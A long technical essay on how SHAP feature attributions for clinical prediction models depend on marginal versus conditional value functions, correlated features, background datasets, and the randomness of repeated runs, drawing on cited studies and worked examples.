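The transfer can produce odd results for individual patients. A patient with an average first test (0) and a raised second test (1) gets a prediction of 0, which is the baseline. Marginal SHAP assigns zero to both tests, but conditional SHAP assigns −0.4 to the first test, which the model uses, and +0.4 to the second, which it ignores.

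With conditional SHAP, the ignored test also appears in importance rankings. If both tests are normally distributed, its mean absolute SHAP value over the whole population is 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the test that determines every prediction. With marginal SHAP, the values are 0 and 0.80.

In real health data, conditional SHAP can assign importance to a measurement that the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model did not include body mass index (BMI), but the paper explained it both with and without BMI on the list of features. When BMI was listed, marginal SHAP gave it no importance. Conditional SHAP gave it a clear share because BMI is correlated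 with features in the model, and the shares of the other four features shrank. A reader of the conditional SHAP plot could easily conclude that the model uses BMI.

### Interchangeable tests

Marginal SHAP never credits a feature the model doesn't use, but its attributions can differ substantially between models that make nearly the same predictions. Suppose two assays of the same substance have a correlation of 0.99. The table shows four models that use them, with attributions for a patient who scores 1 on both.

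| Model | Prediction | Marginal, test 1 | Marginal, test 2 | Conditional, test 1 | Conditional, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| B: *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| C: ½*x*<sub>1</sub> + ½*x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| D: 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.515 | 0.485 |

Across the population, the predictions of B, C and D typically differ from A's by 0.14 or less, while the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1. The models' accuracy would differ little on any realistic test set. Yet marginal SHAP ranks test 1 first in model A and test 2 first in model B. In model D, a high value of test 2 appears to protect the patient. Model D's negative weight on test 2 might be an accident of the training data, or test 2 might be a suppressor that removes noise from test 1.

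The fitting method partly determines which of these models a study ends up with. Lasso regression, which can set some coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other, while ridge regression spreads the weight over both. A marginal ranking that puts creatinine first and eGFR near the bottom may therefore only reflect which of the two the algorithm kept.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give a general argument for conditional SHAP. Two models that make the same predictions for all realistic records always have the same conditional attributions, but their marginal attributions can differ. They demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same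 prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions hardly changed, because other features still contained information about sex.

The four models in the table are not fully interchangeable, which is an argument for marginal SHAP. If the laboratory recalibrates test 1 and all its results shift upwards, model A's predictions will shift and model B's won't. A hospital that maintains the model needs to know which input it uses, and conditional SHAP would hide this.

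### Patients who could not exist

Marginal attributions include the model's output for impossible patients, such as one whose mean arterial pressure is higher than the systolic. This does no harm in a linear model, where changing one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. But a flexible model can make absurd predictions for impossible patients, because its training data contained none and so training never penalised those predictions. Two boosting models that agree on every real patient could therefore disagree widely on impossible ones.

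Frye and colleagues measured how often this leads to wrong explanations, using artificial data for which the right explanation is known. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model that detects outliers, identified these records with 100% accuracy. The correct explanation for an outlier should therefore give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP failed much less often.

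This test puts marginal SHAP at an unusual disadvantage, because the model's only task is to recognise records with broken correlations, and marginal SHAP breaks correlations in most of the records it constructs. The same problem would arise in explaining a program that flags data-entry errors, but it might be much smaller for a mortality model. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of their artificial data, so they could compute conditional SHAP without estimating which records are plausible.

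### Estimating which values are plausible

With real patients, conditional SHAP has to estimate how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, for every subset of features it evaluates. The obvious method, averaging the model's predictions over patients who match on the known features, fails because exact matches are rare. In their 2022 survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average may include only the patient in question. Including patients of similar height helps, but matches become scarce again once several features are known.

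Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed four ways to estimate these distributions:

- assume that all the features follow a joint normal distribution;
- keep each feature's own distribution and assume a normal pattern only for how they vary together (a Gaussian copula);
- weight the training patients by how similar they are to the patient on the known features;
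- use similarity weights when three or fewer features are known, and one of the first two methods otherwise.

They compared the methods on simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional values. In a test with ten skewed, correlated features and a boosting model, ordinary Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.18 per attribution. The normal assumption reduced this to 0.38, similarity weights alone to 0.31, and the two combined to 0.20. Tree SHAP also had an error of 1.18.

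Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP roughly followed the marginal values rather than the conditional ones, even though its path-based version is supposed to take some account of correlation. Researchers who choose it because their features are correlated probably don't get what they expect.

Frye and colleagues proposed two more flexible methods. One trains a neural network to generate plausible values for the missing inputs, and the other trains a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions when some inputs are hidden. In the 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues consider these two methods the most promising and think the second is more practical because it needs only one evaluation per subset. But they point out that researchers can't readily check the accuracy of any of these methods on real data, because the true conditional expectations are unknown. A conditional SHAP plot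 therefore depends on another statistical model, which clinical readers usually don't see.

Conditional SHAP can also be slow to compute. For a linear model of 1,000 genes, estimating the required quantities took six hours on a laptop.

### Which version should a study use?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal SHAP by distinguishing a patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Creatinine and eGFR are linked in the patient, but a user can change one input without changing the other. The inputs cause the model's output, and marginal SHAP computes the average output when some inputs are fixed and the others vary as usual. It is therefore also called "interventional", but the intervention is on the model's inputs rather than the patient, so the name does not mean that the attributions are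 treatment effects.

Rozenfeld agrees and adds a criticism of conditional SHAP. With two features, its values average two causal accounts, one in which the first feature influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. At most one of these can normally be right, and both are wrong if the features merely share a cause. Methods such as those in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead use a causal structure that the analyst supplies. Rozenfeld regards impossible patients as a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that analysts can at least partly fix.

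Aas and colleagues consider a reader of the explanation who knows only some of a patient's features. That reader's best guess of the model's prediction, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is the conditional expectation. For example, someone who knows that creatinine is 300 would not guess that eGFR is normal.

Frye and colleagues add that if a model predicts the true probabilities, conditional SHAP describes how informative each feature is about the outcome itself. They checked this on drug-use survey data with ten yes/no features. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 feature subsets and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional attributions from a single model trained on all ten features.

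Simulations have not settled the dispute, partly because the two sides measure error differently. Janzing and colleagues found that marginal SHAP had smaller errors in their own simulations with linear models, but they measured error against the marginal value, which is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional value. These simulations show how well software computes a given quantity, but not which quantity a clinician needs.

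An example with treatment shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the patients have severe disease, and 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases receive intensive treatment. The model predicts a 30% risk of death for severe cases with intensive treatment and 35% without it. For mild cases, the risks are 5% with it and 10% without it. Treatment therefore lowers the predicted risk by five percentage points at either level of severity, and the average prediction is 20%.

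For a severely ill patient who receives the treatment, marginal SHAP gives the treatment −2.5 percentage points and severity +12.5. Conditional SHAP gives the treatment +2 points and severity +8. The treatment's sign changes because receiving intensive treatment suggests that the patient is severely ill. Both attributions are correct for their own value functions, but a doctor who sees only the second might think that, in the model, the treatment is harmful.

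Chen and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", for people who want to know how a particular model works, and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", for researchers interested in the relationships behind the data.

They tested each use. For the first, they took a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This had to happen, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal attribution is exactly how much the log-odds change when that feature is set to its average.

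The second test, which is more informative, used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a lasso model, ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. But replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, improved the marginal ranking. This worked about as well as conditional SHAP and took seconds instead of hours. The simulated response was a simple sum of the 40 genes plus noise, so the results may not hold for more complicated biology.

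In their 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey also don't choose between the two versions, which they treat as answers to different questions. Marginal SHAP describes how the prediction would change if someone forced an input to its reference value, while conditional SHAP describes how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature. They mainly ask that every paper state which version it used, which seems the right minimum. Marginal SHAP is more defensible for the usual clinical aim of explaining a prediction model, provided that researchers check how far the model had to extrapolate. Conditional SHAP fits better when the aim is to learn which measurements carry information about the outcome, but a measurement can be informative without playing any part in the disease.

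### Four models of myocardial infarction

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, show how rankings vary in a clinical dataset with correlated features. They selected 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained four kinds of model to distinguish those who had had a myocardial infarction from those who hadn't. The models used the same ten features, including high cholesterol and BMI, and most of the features were correlated with others. The four models had comparable accuracy on the 20% of participants held back for testing.

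| Model | Rank of BMI among ten features |
|---|---|
| Boosting (LightGBM) | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 7 |
| Logistic regression | 10 |
| Decision tree | 10 |

The ranks of alcohol consumption and waist-to-hip ratio also varied between models. In the decision tree, the five lowest-ranked features had SHAP values close to zero. Salih and colleagues say that the four models agreed on the three most important features, but this can't be quite right if BMI ranked third in one model and last in two others.

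Researchers could have presented BMI as a leading predictor of infarction if they had used only the boosting model, or dismissed it if they had used only the logistic regression. Correlation could plausibly explain this difference, because a tree that has already split on waist-to-hip ratio gains little from also splitting on BMI. But Salih and colleagues didn't vary the correlation or compare repeated runs of the same model, so they can't separate the effect of correlation from other differences between the models or from chance in a fairly small sample.

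### Grouping correlated features

If the data can't determine how to divide credit between two tests, analysts can report the credit for both together. In the table of interchangeable tests, the two attributions add up to 1 for every model and with either version of SHAP. Analysts should add the signed attributions for each patient before taking absolute values. In model D, the marginal attributions of 2 and −1 add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 3, which would make the pair look three times as important as in model A.

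Aas and colleagues form the groups with a clustering algorithm. The distance between two features is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation, so strongly correlated features are close together whether the correlation is positive or negative. They recommend forming the groups once for the whole dataset, because groups that differed from person to person would make explanations hard to compare. In a dataset on mortgage defaults, clustering reduced 28 features to 12 groups.

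Grouping features still leaves a choice between value functions. For one customer in the mortgage data, the group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional SHAP lowered it most under ordinary Kernel SHAP. Features in different groups can still be correlated, and adding up attributions afterwards doesn't correct for any impossible records used to compute them.

Treating the whole group as a single player from the start is better in this respect, because creatinine and eGFR then always come from the same person. Grouping can also change the totals. In the earlier example of a database that stores one feature under two names, conditional SHAP gave the copies 0.058 each, or about 0.117 together, but gave the single column 0.125.

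Grouping correlated features makes the results less detailed. A study could report that kidney function matters to its model's predictions, but not whether creatinine or eGFR matters more. For features that overlap this much, the finer ranking would be unreliable anyway. Groups based on clinical knowledge, such as one containing all blood-pressure measurements, are often as good as those an algorithm finds.

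### Newer estimators

For the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, Salih (2024) searched three databases and found only seven methods that adapt explanations to correlated features. One uses decision trees to estimate conditional distributions, so it can handle categories such as diagnoses as well as continuous measurements. This is useful for clinical data, where assuming a normal distribution makes little sense for a yes/no feature. Salih concludes that methods based on conditional distributions depend heavily on how well they generate plausible values, which is difficult when there are many features.

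Two of the seven methods, which Salih helped to develop, instead remove the top feature, retrain the model and compare the new ranking with the old one. If creatinine jumps from tenth to first place when eGFR is removed, the two were substitutes, and creatinine's low rank was a poor measure of its value as a predictor. This check doesn't require estimating conditional distributions, but the model has to be fast enough to retrain many times.

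El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, propose a faster estimator that assumes the features follow a joint normal distribution. It samples subsets of highly correlated features less often, then reweights the results to correct for this. They tested it with boosting models on two artificial datasets and two small medical ones, for diabetes (768 people, eight features) and heart disease (303 people, 13 features). Its attributions were close to Kernel SHAP's and varied less between runs.

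Lower variation is useful but doesn't show that the attributions are right. Kernel SHAP normally estimates marginal values, so a method that accounts for strong correlations should often disagree with it. By default, Corr-SHAP replaces the unknown features with their expected values instead of averaging the predictions over many plausible values. The two procedures are equivalent for a linear model but generally not for a boosting model. For example, if the predicted risk jumps when creatinine passes 150, Corr-SHAP would treat a patient with an expected creatinine of 140 as certain to fall below the threshold, even if a third of similar patients are above it.

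## How does the choice of background dataset change an explanation?

SHAP explains how a patient's prediction differs from the average prediction over the background dataset, so a SHAP plot compares the patient with the people in that dataset. If a study replaces a background of all hospital patients with one of patients on a single ward, every attribution can change, even though the model, the patient and the prediction stay the same.

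### An average of one-to-one comparisons

For marginal SHAP, Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that each attribution is an average of comparisons with individual background patients:

$$\phi_i(x;E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b\in E}\phi_i(x;b)$$

Here *φ<sub>i</sub>*(*x*; *b*) is the attribution that feature *i* would receive if patient *b* were the whole background. The result follows from linearity.

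This example uses the two-feature model from the first worked example, with diabetes as feature 1 and heart failure as feature 2. The table shows explanations of the prediction of 0.40 for a patient who has both. In the first four rows, the baseline is the model's prediction for the one background patient.

| Background | Baseline | Diabetes | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient with neither condition | 0.05 | +0.150 | +0.200 |
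| One patient with diabetes only | 0.10 | 0 | +0.300 |
| One patient with heart failure only | 0.15 | +0.250 | 0 |
| One patient with both conditions | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| General population, all four kinds equally common | 0.175 | +0.100 | +0.125 |
| Heart-failure ward, half with diabetes | 0.275 | +0.125 | 0 |

The general-population row is the average of the four rows above it, and the ward row is the average of the two rows for patients with heart failure. Heart failure ranks first when the background is the general population, but receives zero when the background is the ward, where everyone has it. Marginal SHAP always gives a feature exactly zero if every background patient has the same value for it as the patient being explained, however heavily the model relies on that feature.

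The average can also hide large attributions that have opposite signs and cancel out. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, but the largest attribution in more than 60% of the one-to-one comparisons. The same could happen with a middle-aged patient's age, which raises the predicted risk relative to younger people and lowers it relative to older ones.

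### Choosing the comparison group

A general-population background shows what sets a person's risk apart from that of people at large. This suits public health and screening, but for many patients the answer is obvious. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) examines a neural network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man in a US health survey. With the whole survey as the background, age and sex received much of the credit because the survey included many younger people and women. When he was compared only with other older men, sex received no credit, age received less and physical activity received much more.

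Chen and colleagues suggest that physical activity gained importance because it prolongs active life, particularly in older people. The comparison can't establish this, since the model and the man were the same in both plots. The attribution could have risen because older men's activity levels differ from those of the whole survey population, or because the model combines activity with age or sex.

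They recommend choosing backgrounds by features that patients can't change, such as age and sex. To test this, they replaced each man's top-ranked features with the average values for older men, and the predictions moved more when the ranking came from the matched background. The test favours that background almost by design, because the replacement values come from the same group. The result shows that attributions from the matched background answer the narrower question, so it supports using them only when a clinician is asking that question.

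With healthy controls as the background, the explanation describes what distinguishes the patient from someone without the disease. *XOmiVAE*, a neural network that recognises 33 types of tumour from gene activity, explained its breast-cancer predictions against random training samples and then against normal breast tissue. The two lists of the top 50 genes had only 25 genes in common. The random samples came from many organs, so genes that merely identify breast tissue could also rank high. Normal breast tissue is the better comparison for finding genes that mark the cancer.

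Controls can also be matched to each patient. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (Meyer, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) estimates a person's biological age from routine blood tests. The background for each person is a set of healthy people within 2.5 years of the same age, so the attributions show which results make that person look older or younger than healthy peers.

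A doctor deciding whom to see first probably wants to compare a patient with others on the same ward. Merrick and Taly give a similar example from lending, in which a model rejected an applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28. With all applicants as the background, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applicants as the background, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A hospital could similarly explain why a model flagged a patient by comparing that patient with those the model did not flag.

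A single reference patient gives the simplest comparison, such as "Why is this patient's risk higher than that of a 50-year-old with normal test results?" But the answer depends on which reference patient is chosen. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) used the lowest house price in a dataset as the reference for a price model, so most features appeared to raise the price. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's advice to use a single baseline only when an informative reference value exists. The normal range of a blood test might provide one, but age and sex have no obvious normal value.

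Matching the background to the clinical question has drawbacks. A narrow group leaves fewer patients to average over, and it hides the influence of the features that define the group. For example, comparing an older man with other older men can't show how much the model relies on sex. However, Chen and colleagues point out that a narrower background could reduce the number of implausible hybrid records. Researchers can also report results for two backgrounds, provided that they state which question each one answers.

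### Equal weights, unequal attributions

The description of marginal SHAP as "true to the model" needs a qualification, as a simple model shows. Suppose a model adds two measurements, *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. Each measurement has the same effect on the prediction, because raising either by one unit raises the prediction by one. In the background dataset, *x*<sub>1</sub> is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and *x*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 3.

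Consider a patient who scores 0 on both. Since the model is additive, each attribution is the patient's score minus the background average:

$$\phi_1 = 0-\frac{-1+2}{2}=-0.5,\qquad \phi_2 = 0-\frac{0+3}{2}=-1.5$$

The two attributions add up to −2, the difference between the prediction of 0 and the baseline of 2. The second measurement looks three times as important as the first only because the patient is further below the background average on it. A patient at the top of both ranges, with scores of 2 and 3, would have an attribution of 1.5 for each measurement. The first patient's attributions would also be equal if the hospital used a background in which both measurements averaged 0.5.

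The spread of the background also matters when the model is curved. Let *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>², and suppose both measurements average 0 in the background but have standard deviations of 1 and 10. The average of each squared term is that measurement's variance, so a patient at 0 on both receives SHAP values of −1 for the first and −100 for the second. The values differ even though the patient is average on both measurements and the formula again treats them identically.

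With yes/no features, the one that is rarer in the background tends to get more of the credit. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring rule that recommends an applicant only if he is both male and a good lifter. In their background, 90% of applicants are male and 50% are good lifters. For an applicant who is both, marginal SHAP gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. The symmetry axiom still holds, because the two features add different amounts in the game this background creates.

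Marginal SHAP is true to the model in the sense that a feature the model never uses receives zero attribution with any background. The sizes of the other attributions depend on both the model and the background. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model and report different importance for the same blood test simply because their patients differ. The same problem arises when studies compare subgroups using pooled or group-specific backgrounds.

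### Balanced backgrounds for rare outcomes

Usually, most patients in a clinical dataset don't have the outcome that the model predicts. Liu, Ning and colleagues argue in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* that this imbalance distorts SHAP plots. They propose using equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, both in the background dataset and among the patients whose predictions are explained.

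Liu and colleagues tested this on 44,918 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database, 8.8% of whom died in hospital. A neural network predicted death from 21 measurements, including age, vital signs and laboratory tests. They explained its predictions with Deep SHAP, a fast way to approximate SHAP values for neural networks, using a background dataset in which either 8.8% or 50% of the patients had died.

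The balanced background left the most and least important features largely in place but reordered others. Heart rate, lactate, platelets and several blood-pressure measurements rose in the ranking, while creatinine, chloride, haemoglobin, temperature and anion gap fell. Balancing the patients being explained as well reversed some of these changes, moving creatinine, chloride and temperature back up the ranking and heart rate back down.

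Liu and colleagues also marked 14 "abnormal points" in the original beeswarm plot, which were patients whose attribution for a feature departed from the general trend. Eleven disappeared when they used the balanced background, and two more disappeared when they also balanced the explained patients. The remaining point was a patient with one of the highest chloride levels, whom they regard as a true outlier.

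A tidier plot isn't necessarily more accurate, because an unusual attribution can be correct if the model combines features in an unusual way for that patient. The study had no known correct values to compare with. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unbalanced background probably overestimates the attributions of patients who die. But these patients' predicted risks may be far above the cohort average, in which case large attributions are correct when the comparison is with the average patient.

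They also retrained the network using only the top features from each ranking and compared the results by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Balancing both datasets raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.747 with three features and from 0.772 to 0.775 with five. From twelve features onwards, the two rankings performed almost identically. The largest gain, 0.014, is about the same as the margin of error for the full model's AUC of 0.827. The balanced ranking may help in choosing a very short list of predictors, but the evidence is modest and comes from one model and one database.

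A balanced background dataset, in which half the patients died, contains only real patients, but no ordinary intensive-care unit has a death rate of 50%. Suppose the average predicted risk is 5% among survivors and 40% among patients who died. The baseline is then about 8% with the original mix of patients and 22.5% with the balanced one. For a patient with a predicted risk of 15%, the attributions add up to +7 percentage points with the original mix and −7.5 with the balanced one. A doctor reading the second plot could mistake this patient for a low-risk one, although the predicted risk is nearly twice the average in the original mix.

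Because marginal SHAP averages one-to-one comparisons, an explanation with a balanced background is the average of two explanations, one comparing the patient with survivors and the other with patients who died. Showing the two separately would be clearer, since a clinician can picture each group. If a small random background might contain too few deaths, the analyst can include more patients who died and give each of them less weight, so that patients who died still make up 8.8% of the average.

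### Cluster centres instead of patients

Large backgrounds make SHAP slow to compute, so analysts often compress them. The usual method is k-means clustering, which groups similar patients and replaces each group with its average. The software then weights each average by the size of its group.

Compressing the background dataset loses nothing in a linear model, because the prediction for an average patient equals the average prediction. In other models it can lose a lot. In the example with two squared measurements, compressing the background to a single centre at (0, 0) changes the attributions from −1 and −100 to zero for both. If both measurements are normally distributed and the analyst instead uses two centres, one for patients with positive values of *x*<sub>2</sub> and one for those with negative values, the attributions are 0 and about −64. More centres would come closer to the original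 attributions, but would still lose some of the spread within each group, including rare extreme values to which a risk model may respond strongly.

A centre may also describe a patient who could not exist. If 40% of a group has diabetes, its centre has a diabetes value of 0.4 unless the software rounds it. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 will treat the whole group as non-diabetic.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, regard compressing the background as changing the quantity being estimated, not merely making the estimate rougher. In their tests on lending, income and diabetes data, compressing with k-means made results more consistent across runs, but the attributions could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. Researchers who check only whether results repeat could easily miss this discrepancy.

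Using a smaller background dataset doesn't always change the explanation much. In the house-price example from *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, random, k-means and full-data backgrounds gave very similar explanations. But in experiments on more than 50 datasets, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) found that clustering often led to higher errors. In their paper, *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, they recommend kernel thinning, which selects real records that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. It often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many records.

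### Reporting the background

*The application of explainable artificial intelligence XAI in electronic health record research*, a 2024 review by Caterson, covers 76 studies, 63 of which used SHAP, and finds their reporting of methods deficient. Software defaults make it easy to leave out the background dataset. According to AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, Amazon's tool builds a baseline by clustering if the user doesn't supply one. The path-based version of Tree SHAP needs no separate background dataset, so its users may not notice that the training patients serve as the reference.

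To make the background reproducible, a paper should report where the patients came from, how the researchers selected them, how many there were and what share had the outcome. It should also report whether the software used real records or cluster centres, and with what weights. "We used k-means" is ambiguous, because Chen and colleagues used it to find a group of real people, while Liu and colleagues used it to sample the patients they explained. The paper should include the random seed, since small random backgrounds can produce noticeably different rankings, and the baseline with its scale, so that readers can check what the attributions add up to.

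*RelShap* (2026) argues that drawing the background from the training data or from the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. It also cites evidence that heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated backgrounds can distort explanations substantially, which is a good reason to choose the comparison group before looking at the plots.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) gives a useful example of how to report a background dataset. Its system predicts deterioration in cardiac intensive care, and the background is 100 five-minute windows of patient data, drawn uniformly at random from the training set with a fixed seed. Boulanger notes that only four or five of these windows would be expected to precede a deterioration, since 4.4% of all windows do. The paper also withdraws an earlier description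 of the sample as "representative", because the word implied that the sample was stratified, which it was not.

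## How repeatable is an importance ranking?

A random background of 100 patients is one draw out of many, and another draw would give somewhat different attributions. Other parts of an importance ranking could also have turned out differently. The mean absolute SHAP value of feature *j* is

$$I_j=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\bigl|\phi_j(x;\,f,E)\bigr|$$

where *T* is the set of patients whose predictions the study explains, *f* is the model and *E* is the background dataset. Researchers could draw another background, or the software could sample other combinations of features. They could retrain the same model with another random seed, or choose a different model of similar accuracy. They could also have recruited other patients, which would change both the patients they explain and the patients they train on.

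Some papers put a confidence interval around each bar of the importance plot by bootstrapping the test set. The software repeatedly draws patients from *T* with replacement and recomputes the average. The model and the background stay the same.

| What could have been different | Does a test-set bootstrap capture it? |
|---|---|
| Background patients and sampled feature combinations | No |
| Random seed used in training | No |
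| Type or settings of the model | No |
| Patients whose predictions the study explains | Yes |
| Patients used to train the model | No |

Suppose the size of a feature's attributions has a standard deviation of 0.04 across 817 test patients. The 95% confidence interval for the mean size is then about ±0.003. Computing attributions for four times as many patients would halve that interval, but the feature's importance would shift just as much if the researchers retrained the model.

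Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, computed intervals of this kind for models that predict whether both of a donor's kidneys will go unused. They used data on 4,080 deceased organ donors in Germany. They trained each model once with a fixed seed, then resampled the 817 test donors 2,000 times. In the boosting model and the logistic regression, the donor's age was about twice as important as the next feature, and its interval did not overlap with any other feature's. Age's lead in these two models therefore does not depend on which donors were in the test set.

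The intervals are less informative about the lower ranks, because the choice of features was unstable. For each type of model, the researchers searched for a subset of about 500 features that predicted well. Among the 50 best subsets for one type, two subsets typically shared only 41–45% of their combined features, compared with 29–32% for random subsets. Schliephacke and colleagues advise against reading much into whether a particular feature appears in a model's top ten.

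### Running the software again

Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" when repeated runs give different explanations of the same prediction. They studied four datasets using a decision tree, a random forest, a boosting model and two neural networks. Each explanation used 100 background records. They ran each set-up five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare for every person. They changed the explainer's seed but kept the trained model in one set of runs, and changed the model's seed but kept the explainer's settings in another.

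They compared each pair of explanations in three ways. Euclidean distance measures how much the attributions differ overall. The top-three Jaccard distance is the fraction of features in either top-three list that appear in only one of them. Rank-biased overlap compares the whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. For each measure, they set a threshold using randomly generated explanations and counted how many pairs exceeded it.

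The table shows results for one of the neural networks, a transformer, with Kernel SHAP and random backgrounds. All five runs used the same trained model.

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |

The top-ranked feature was more stable in the small datasets. It differed in 6% of pairs for diabetes, 4% for German Credit, and 43% for Give Me Some Credit. For 11% of the 79 diabetes test patients, at least one of the five runs ranked a different feature first.

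By Euclidean distance, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% in all four datasets. A made-up example shows how both results can be true.

| Feature | Attribution in run 1 | Attribution in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Body mass index | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Age | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Insulin | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Blood pressure | 0.028 | 0.031 |

Between the two runs, no attribution changes by more than 0.003, and the Euclidean distance is only 0.0045. But the top three features are glucose, body mass index and age in run 1, and glucose, blood pressure and insulin in run 2. Only glucose is in both lists, out of five features in total, so the Jaccard distance is 0.8. When several attributions are nearly equal, tiny changes can reorder them.

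The thresholds also partly explain the contrast between the measures. For eight features, the formula that Hwang and colleagues use gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.12, which is lenient when the absolute attributions total about 0.4. The Jaccard threshold is so low that replacing a single feature in the top three exceeds it. A clinician might not mind if two features with attributions of 0.030 and 0.029 changed places, unless a paper had listed only one of them as a "top predictor".

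Some changes were larger. For one loan applicant with a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 across five runs, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. No two runs gave the same top three features, so an explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. This applicant was unusual, since the median applicant in that dataset had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs.

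Larger backgrounds made the rankings more repeatable. In Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 background records to 19% with 1,600. For diabetes, disagreement fell to zero when the background included all 313 training patients. Its eight features give only 256 combinations, so the software could try them all, and no random sampling remained. German Credit has 65,536 combinations, of which the software tried 1,024, and the top three differed in roughly 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks even with the full background.

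Averaging over a cohort doesn't remove this noise, because every patient in a run is compared with the same background sample, so its peculiarities affect all their explanations. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, had already found unstable cohort rankings in MIMIC-III, the intensive-care data also used in the balanced-background study. They explained one neural network's predictions of death for 13,476 patients, using 100 random backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 patients.

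With ten times as many background patients, the variance of the SHAP values, summed over all patients, fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 271 to 24 for systolic blood pressure. This is close to the tenfold drop expected from sampling theory. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so ten times the computing reduces it only about threefold.

Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and scored how often two rankings placed the same features next to each other in the same order. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The average score rose from 0.43 with 100 background patients to 0.64 with 1,000. The second quarter was the least stable, at 0.27 and 0.48, while the top quarter scored 0.48 and 0.66. The score is strict, since swapping two neighbours breaks up to three adjacent pairs, but the results suggest that readers should trust the middle of a ranking least.

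Tree SHAP avoids much of this noise. Two runs of its path-based version on the same model and patients give the same ranking. If the analyst supplies a random background sample instead, drawing another sample will change the values. Tree SHAP can't remove variation in the model itself. Many boosting models use random subsets of patients or features to build each tree, so retraining with a new seed produces a new model with its own exact SHAP values.

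### Retraining the model

On the two small datasets used by Hwang and colleagues, retraining with a new seed usually changed explanations more than drawing a new background did, though some models were exceptions. On the two large datasets, the background mattered more.

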